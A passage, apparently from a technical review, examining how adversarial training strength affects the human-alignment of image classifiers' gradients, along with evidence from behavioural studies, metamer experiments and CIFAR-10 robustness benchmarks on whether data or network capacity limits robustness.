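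The table has no error bars, but the scatter in its values gives a rough idea of the noise. If the true overlap were the same at the four weakest settings, their standard deviation of about 0.54 points would measure the variation between training runs. Two runs would then typically differ by 0.54 × √2 ≈ 0.76 points. The top-5% overlap rises by 0.80 points between ε = 0 and ε = 1, which is too small a rise to distinguish from noise.

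The drop at ε = 5 is larger, with overlap 1.7 points below the average of the other four settings for the top 5% and 1.6 points below for the top 10%. With only four values to estimate the scatter, gaps of this size would occur by chance between 5% and 10% of the time. The two rows come from the same gradients, so they are not independent evidence. Three or four networks per setting would be enough to show whether the drop is real.

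The gaze and bird-box scores measure different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. On the bird boxes, a similarly small average change raised the score by 17.6 points. A box covers the whole bird, while the experts concentrated on particular parts, such as the head, so gradients can move from the background onto the bird without moving towards the part the experts looked at.

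Gaze overlap can rise much further when the training uses the gaze data. In a separate sweep, Gong and colleagues penalised the gradient mainly where experts did not look. The top-5% overlap rose steadily from 33.42% to 50.62% at ε = 5, while accuracy fell from 67.58% to 64.99%. A limit in the measure therefore does not explain the flat curve under plain ℓ2 training. Gong and colleagues conclude that networks and experts rely on different features, even when both sets are useful.

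### Asking people what they see

Behavioural experiments test whether a network's gradients can change what participants see, so they don't rely on the researchers' own judgement. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet at ℓ2 radii of 0, 1, 3 and 10. They altered photographs by following a network's gradient for many steps, within a fixed ℓ2 budget. Each altered photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the 119 participants chose one of nine categories, such as "dog" or "crab".

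In one experiment, the alterations pushed the photograph away from its true category. With the network trained at radius 3 and a budget of 30, or about 20 brightness steps per value, roughly 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. The networks trained at radius 1 and radius 10 were less effective at the same budget. The ordinary network's alterations had almost no effect on people.

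In another experiment, the alterations pushed the photograph towards a chosen category. At a budget of 30, the networks trained at radius 3 and radius 10 both led participants to choose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Gaziv and colleagues also scored each network by the smallest budget it needed to have a clear effect. The scores were 9 for radius 3, 11 for radius 10 and 196 for radius 1. The budgets in this analysis went up to only 30, so the units of the scores are unclear and the ranking is more reliable than the numbers. The team took the ranking as a sign that an optimal training strength exists. The evidence that radius 10 is too strong comes mainly from the first experiment, because the radius 3 and radius 10 networks nearly tied in the second.

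In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used the same networks for the opposite purpose, altering photographs to make the correct category easier to recognise. Participants saw each photograph for 17 milliseconds and chose among 16 kinds of animal. Alterations guided by the radius-3 network improved participants' accuracy more than those guided by the radius-1 or radius-10 networks.

The radius-3 network also best predicted which photographs people would misclassify. Talbot and colleagues based this prediction on the logit of the correct class, without using gradients, so the advantage of the intermediate radius extends beyond how gradients look.

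The agreement between these two studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because both use the same three robust networks. If the radius-10 network happened to train badly, it would do worse in every test. Low accuracy alone probably doesn't explain its worse results. Talbot and colleagues tested a radius-3 network at different points during training, and its predictions of human errors stopped improving long before its accuracy did.

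The best radius also depends on the task. Talbot and colleagues found that their networks could not learn finer distinctions, such as between moth species or types of skin lesion, at a radius of 3, so they used 1 for these tasks. Margeloiu and colleagues used skin photographs from the same collection, trained at radii up to 9 and preferred 3 to 5. Their networks had to separate only three equally common classes, while Talbot's had to separate seven, some of them rare.

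### Images that match only inside the network

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) changed random noise until it produced nearly the same activations as a photograph at a chosen layer of a network. They call the result a model metamer. If people and the network ignore the same differences between images, people should recognise the same kind of object in the metamer as in the photograph.

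Metamers from the late layers of ordinary networks mostly looked like noise. Adversarial training made them much easier to recognise, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. Penalising rough images while generating the metamers helped an ordinary network, but less than adversarial training did, so adversarial training does more than make the metamers smoother.

Among 25 adversarially trained vision networks, however, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (rank correlation 0.31, P = 0.099). Recognisability could still peak at an intermediate level of robustness, because a rank correlation detects only a steady trend and would be close to zero if recognisability rose and then fell by the same amount. Plotting metamer recognition against training radius for a single architecture would be a better test.

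Feather and colleagues varied the radius in one network for recognising spoken words. Adversarial training on the sound wave with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 made the network's metamers more recognisable to 20 listeners, but a radius of 1 gave no significant improvement over ordinary training (P = 0.59). A second architecture did improve at that radius. A larger radius can apparently cancel the benefit in one network but not in another, although two radii are too few to establish that the benefit peaks.

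### Where the best radius lies

The radii in the table are ℓ2, though this is an assumption for the bird-box radii. The last column gives the best radius as an average change per pixel value, in brightness steps out of 255.

| Study | Yardstick | Strengths tested | Best | Brightness steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Boxes around birds | 0, 0.5, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Gong and colleagues | Experts' gaze on birds | 0 to 5 | None clear | – |
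| Margeloiu and colleagues | Researchers' own judgement | 0 to 9 | 3 to 5 | 2.0 to 3.3 |
| Gaziv and colleagues | Categories people report | 0, 1, 3, 10 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Talbot and colleagues | Accuracy and errors of people | 0, 1, 3, 10 | 3 | 2.0 |

In four of the five studies, a moderate radius did better than both ordinary training and the largest radius tested. This is reasonable evidence that networks are most useful to people at an intermediate radius. The best radii differ at least sixfold, though, so the results don't point to one that is best for every task. The tested radii are also far apart. Gaziv and colleagues tested none between 3 and 10, so the best radius for their task could be 2 or 6.

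The support for the peak reported by Srinivas and colleagues is less direct, because they compared the gradient at the photograph itself with the score, whereas Gaziv and Talbot followed gradients over many steps and the bird boxes measure only location. Among these sweeps, only the one by Margeloiu and colleagues included human judgements of how the plain gradient looks at each radius, and the researchers made those judgements themselves. Feather and colleagues give a reason for caution about such judgements. They always looked at examples informally before running an experiment, and this revealed the largest effects but did not reliably predict the rest.

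### Good looks and faithfulness

A gradient that looks good to people does not necessarily describe the network well. Every gradient is faithful in the narrow sense that it gives the exact rate of change for a tiny step. If an ordinary network is highly sensitive to static, a gradient that looks like static describes it accurately. It is harder to tell whether the gradient also shows which features of the image the network relies on.

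In one of Margeloiu's skin photographs, the map highlighted hairs for the network trained at a radius of 1 and the lesion for those trained at larger radii. If the first network did use the hairs, its map was useful because it exposed the mistake, even though the later maps look better. Digitally removing the hairs and checking whether that network's prediction changes would show whether it used them.

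Recognisable gradients are also not enough to identify what a network relies on. Ganz and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many ways to make an image look more like a given class. One dog classifier might depend on ears and another on fur, and both could have gradients that people recognise as a dog. The shape of a logit gradient can even come from a function that is added equally to every logit and so has no effect on the predicted probabilities.

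Gong and colleagues ran two checks that rule out the worst case, in which a map only traces the edges of the photograph, regardless of what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and the maps changed until they were blank. They also adversarially trained a network on shuffled labels, and it gave the same output for every image, so its gradient was zero everywhere.

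These checks don't show how faithfulness changes with training strength, but a test based on removing pixels and retraining comes closer to doing so. In Gong's version, a higher score means that pixels with large gradients are more useful for classification than those with small ones. On ten ImageNet classes, the score was 1.81 after ordinary training and 2.95, 2.12 and 1.97 at ℓ∞ strengths of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. The score, which doesn't use human judgement, therefore peaked at an intermediate strength. Like other retraining scores, though, it measures only which pixels are useful to a new network.

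Senthilkumar's (2024) thesis, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, more explicitly separates plausibility from faithfulness in counterfactuals, which are inputs altered until a network assigns them to another class. A counterfactual is plausible if it resembles real examples of that class, and faithful if it matches what the network has learned about the class. Senthilkumar generated counterfactuals with a method designed to keep them faithful, then measured how far they were from real examples.

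On MNIST, this distance fell from 0.390 for an ordinary network to 0.262, 0.236 and 0.221 for networks trained at ℓ∞ radii of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. The last network still classified 96.9% of clean digits correctly, so the sweep stops before the range where we would expect alignment to decline. On tabular housing data, adversarial training instead raised the distance from 2.36 to between 2.63 and 2.88, so explanations designed to be faithful became less plausible.

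The same can happen to gradients. The linear classifier's gradient describes the classifier perfectly at every radius, but it turns away from the Bayes direction at larger radii because the classifier itself has changed.

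## Whether the Bayes classifier or the trained network sets the limit

Srinivas and colleagues want researchers to rethink the standard training objectives and benchmarks for robustness, which do not separate on-manifold from off-manifold robustness. Their guiding principle is that a model should not be more robust than the Bayes classifier. This assumes that the images set a limit on robustness and that networks past the similarity peak have crossed it. But a small network trained on few images could lose accuracy and similarity well before reaching any such limit.

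### Three meanings of "more robust than the Bayes classifier"

"More robust" could mean that the network has a shorter input gradient. Suppose an image has one pixel, which is always 1 in class A and −1 in class B, and the classes are equally common. After adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the Bayes classifier's log odds for class A (the logarithm of A's probability divided by B's) are 2x/σ² at pixel value x. Their slope is 8 at σ = 0.5 and 32 at σ = 0.25. But the slope of the probability at x = 1 falls from 0.003 to practically zero, because the classifier becomes more certain. Halving σ therefore makes the Bayes classifier less robust as measured by the slope of the log odds, but more robust as measured by the slope of the probability at x = 1.

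A second meaning is a wider margin, the distance from an image to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. In the one-pixel example, the margin is 1 at every σ. In other cases, the same clean data has several Bayes classifiers with very different margins. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct images in which every pixel but the last is 1 or −1. A fixed rule determines the label, also 1 or −1, from these pixels, and the last pixel is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

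One classifier for these images uses only the last pixel, and another applies the rule to the signs of the other pixels. Both label every clean image correctly, so both are Bayes classifiers. A perturbation slightly larger than δ is enough to make the first mislabel an image, but the second stays correct under any perturbation smaller than 1. A network that matched the second would be as accurate as the first and far more robust.

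The third meaning is that the network assigns the same label throughout a ball in which the true label changes. If a change smaller than ε turns a photograph of a horse into one of a deer, a network that labels both "horse" is wrong about the deer. The extra robustness is itself a mistake only in this third sense. The Gaussian example reaches an extreme case at ε = ‖μ‖, where the adversary can remove the whole difference between the classes.

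### What should change with scale

If the limit comes from the images, the training strength at which clean accuracy and gradient-score similarity fall should be about the same however large the network and its training set are. If it comes from capacity, the amount of data or optimisation, that strength should rise as these improve. If both contribute, it would rise for a while and then stop.

In the linear example, as adversarial training gets stronger, similarity to the noise-free Bayes direction peaks long before accuracy clearly drops, and the data alone determine the strength at which it peaks. Scaling up a deep network could therefore raise the strength at which accuracy drops without changing the strength at which similarity peaks.

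### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image of a different class. If the smallest of these distances is 2r, balls of radius r around images of different classes do not overlap. For each dataset, the table gives r and the attack radius that the team considered typical.

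| Dataset | Typical attack radius | Half the smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.106 (27/255) |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.090 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues excluded a few duplicated or very noisy images. They also proved that when classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust to perturbations of size r. This classifier assigns an image to the class with the nearest member. An image of class y is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A perturbation of size r changes each distance by at most r, so class y remains at least as near as any other.

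The CIFAR-10 networks of Shaeiri and colleagues lost 12 points of clean accuracy when the training radius rose from 8/255 to 16/255. Overlap between the measured balls cannot explain this drop, because both radii are well below 27/255. A radius slightly above r affects only the closest pairs, which fits the same team's success on MNIST at a radius of 0.4.

These distances are in ℓ∞, while the adversarial sweeps of gradient-score similarity used ℓ2. Two images that are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ are at least 0.212 apart in ℓ2, and exactly that far apart if they differ in only one pixel. Real photographs of different classes differ in many pixels, so their ℓ2 separation is probably much larger.

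The theorem also does not determine what the gradient looks like. With ℓ2 distance, the gradient of the distance to another class points from that class's nearest image to the image being classified. Displayed as a picture, it is the difference between the two images, which need not resemble the score. A classifier can therefore be accurate and robust without high gradient-score similarity.

### Perturbations that change the label

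An attack can construct an image that people may see as another class, even if the nearest real photograph of that class is far away. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found such images on CIFAR-10 at a radius of only 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They attacked their best network with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members then classified the attacked images and afterwards the originals. GPT-4 also classified the attacked images.

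The raters' average accuracy was about 64% on the attacked images, 25% lower than on the originals. The team called an attacked image valid if two of the four raters, or one confident rater, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

The measured distances between classes therefore overestimate the radius at which labels start to conflict. On CIFAR-10, some conflicts already occur at 8/255, less than a third of the 27/255 in the table. But they are too few to explain most of the network's errors. Invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set, and the network failed on another 19.0% whose label the raters could still recognise.

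The split is approximate because only three researchers judged the images, and they knew what the study was about. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so one designed to fool people might find more conflicts between labels. These conflicts should become more common at larger radii, such as the 16/255 that Addepalli and colleagues discuss, and so account for more of the errors there than at 8/255.

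Bartoldson and colleagues also forecast what unlimited scale would achieve. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated images and fitted the loss under attack as

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the loss approaches E. For generated images of perfect quality, this corresponds to an accuracy of about 90% under attack. The average person would reach 90.46% on the attacked test set, assuming that people recognise every image the network got right.

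The agreement suggests that the images do set a limit, but the forecast extrapolates far beyond the team's best network. That network took a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and the team estimates that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰.

Label smoothing during training may also affect E. It gave the correct class a target probability of about 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. If the test loss used the same targets, even a perfect classifier would have a loss of 0.50, close to the two fitted values of E, 0.48 and 0.52. The forecast would then reflect the smoothing more than any conflict between images.

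### More data and larger networks at the same radius

Training on images generated by diffusion models has greatly reduced the accuracy lost to robust training. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) generated up to 50 million CIFAR-10 images with the diffusion model of Karras and colleagues and used the images to train WideResNets, which are ResNets with more channels per layer. The first row of the table shows an earlier network that Gowal and colleagues trained without generated images. WRN-70-16 is a WideResNet with 70 layers and 16 times the standard width.

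| Trained by | Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 50 million | 92.27% | 67.17% |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
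| Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

An ordinary WRN-28-10 has a clean accuracy of 94.78%, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks. The gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and robust training at 8/255 has therefore shrunk from roughly ten points to one or two. That comparison somewhat overstates the progress, because ordinary training might also benefit from generated images, and the networks in the later rows trained for longer. Under the ℓ2 norm, which the similarity sweeps used, the clean accuracy of WRN-70-16 at radius 0.5 rose from 90.9% without generated images to 95.54% with 50 million.

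RobustBench lists three networks that Gowal and colleagues trained with 100 million generated images, and among them network size affects robustness more than clean accuracy. The smallest, a variant of the ResNet-18 used in the similarity sweeps, has 87.35% clean accuracy and 58.50% accuracy under attack. WRN-28-10 reaches 87.50% and 63.38%, and WRN-70-16 reaches 88.74% and 66.10%.

The WideResNet of Bartoldson and colleagues still led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026. MeanSparse, a modified version of it, initially scored 75.28%, but stronger attacks lowered this to 73.10%. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack for a large vision transformer.

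Wu and colleagues also trained a smaller transformer at a fixed radius of 8/255 for 1,000 epochs, varying only the mix of training images. Clean accuracy was 77.16% with only the original training images and 94.41% with only generated images. Robust training does not explain the whole difference, because transformers need a lot of data even without an adversary. But the 77% clean accuracy at this radius was clearly not a limit set by the images.

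At the same radius, different networks lose very different amounts of accuracy. Bunzel (2026) compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture in *VanillaBench*. Among 41 CIFAR-10 networks with an exact match, the loss of clean accuracy at 8/255 ranged from 2.18 to 15.76 percentage points.

### A sweep with two network sizes

These comparisons hold the radius fixed, so they do not show where accuracy begins to fall along a sweep. Yang and colleagues ran a small test of this on MNIST, training two convolutional networks with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The penalty's weight β is the training strength, and the radius stays at 0.1. Steepness in the table is the largest change in output per unit of ℓ∞ distance that an attack found around each test image, averaged over all of them.

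| β | Smaller network, clean accuracy | Smaller network, steepness | Larger network, clean accuracy | Larger network, steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.26% | 9.69 | 99.58% | 4.74 |
| 3 | 98.96% | 7.83 | 99.57% | 2.14 |
| 6 | 97.54% | 2.87 | 99.59% | 1.36 |

At β = 6, the smaller network's sensitivity and accuracy have both dropped, but the larger network is even less sensitive and has lost no accuracy. The digits therefore allow a classifier that is both less sensitive and more accurate than the smaller network, so the smaller network's errors are not evidence that it is more robust than the data permit. Its accuracy on the training images was also only 97.50%, which suggests limited capacity or incomplete optimisation.

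This is direct evidence that a drop in accuracy does not prove excessive robustness. It covers only digits, three strengths of adversarial training and a drop of under two points, and Yang and colleagues did not use a score to compare gradients.

The best strength also varies with architecture on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues found β = 5 best for robust accuracy with WideResNets, while Wu and colleagues found β = 3 best with their transformer. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered the transformer's clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% and its accuracy under attack from 71.22% to 70.69%.

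### Why a robust classifier can be hard to learn

The nearest-class classifier of Yang and colleagues needs every possible image of each class, whereas a network has to generalise from a sample. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their adversarially trained network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 43.5% of attacked test images, so most of the failure was in generalisation. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the gap. With TRADES at β = 6, it raised accuracy on attacked test images from 48.58% to 52.32% without reducing clean accuracy.

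Prach and Lampert prove that this kind of gap can be almost total. In their construction, the label depends on the large pixels through a rule chosen at random from all possible rules, so the label for one pattern gives no information about the labels for other patterns. For a training set of 50,000 images, the proof uses 23-pixel images. The first 22 pixels have about 4.2 million possible patterns, and the training set can contain at most 1.2% of them.

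An adversary that sets the last pixel to zero forces the classifier to guess the label of every unseen pattern, so no learning method can average more than about 50.6% accuracy under attack. A perfectly robust classifier still exists, and a classifier that reads the last pixel is perfect on clean images. The adversary has not changed any true label, and the limit in this case comes from the size of the training set.

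CIFAR-10 somewhat resembles this construction. Prach and Lampert split its images into 3,072 independent directions, ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 left only about 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy. An ordinary network using only the first 16, which contain 72% of the variance, reached about 43% on test images. Small-variance directions are therefore very useful to an ordinary classifier, but even a weak adversary can overwrite them.

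The team also trained networks whose outputs cannot change faster than their inputs, which guarantees robustness within a known distance. One of them was provably robust on almost every training image at an ℓ2 radius of 1, but it did much worse on test images. Doubling the training data raised the share of test images with guaranteed robustness at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 by about five percentage points. Prach and Lampert conclude that network capacity is not the current bottleneck on this dataset, although larger datasets would benefit from larger networks.

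This conclusion may not hold for the strongest training in a sweep, where optimisation can become the main obstacle, as it did when Shaeiri and colleagues trained from random weights at large radii. More data alone might delay the fall in accuracy only until training reaches that strength.

### Robustness benchmarks

RobustBench largely avoids what would be the main risk with a benchmark, rewarding networks for ignoring useful features. It counts an image as correct only if the network gives the right label under attack, so a network that gave every image the same label would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Very strong training therefore lowers a network's rank if it greatly reduces accuracy, as it would for the network that Shaeiri and colleagues trained at 32/255.

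The benchmark marks a network wrong when an attack changes an image's true label and the network's prediction changes to match. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing these invalid images, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score from 90.46% to 96.46%. This follows part of Srinivas and colleagues' advice without requiring the Bayes classifier. However, the images to remove are identified using attacks on one network, and attacks on another might make different images invalid.

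The best networks still trail human performance by 17 points, which suggests that they are not robust enough at 8/255. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* reaches a similar conclusion from the much larger sets of images that networks confidently assign to each class. A network can still be too insensitive to one feature and too sensitive to another, which a single accuracy figure cannot show. Measuring on-manifold and off-manifold sensitivity separately, as Srinivas and colleagues suggest, would help detect this. Their upper limit is harder to apply because the Bayes classifier for photographs is unknown.

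### No similarity sweep at larger scale

The evidence that the limit moves outward is only about accuracy, because nobody appears to have run the gradient-score similarity sweep with larger networks or more training data.

Repeating the experiment with generated training images would require a different reference score, because the diffusion models that supplied the scores for Srinivas and colleagues also generated the training images for Wang and colleagues. A classifier trained on those images could learn the diffusion model's errors, which might partly explain any resemblance between its gradient and the score. The problem would be greater with the method in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), which aligns the classifier's internal representations with those of a diffusion model. Taking the score from a diffusion model with a different architecture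 and separate training images would reduce the problem.
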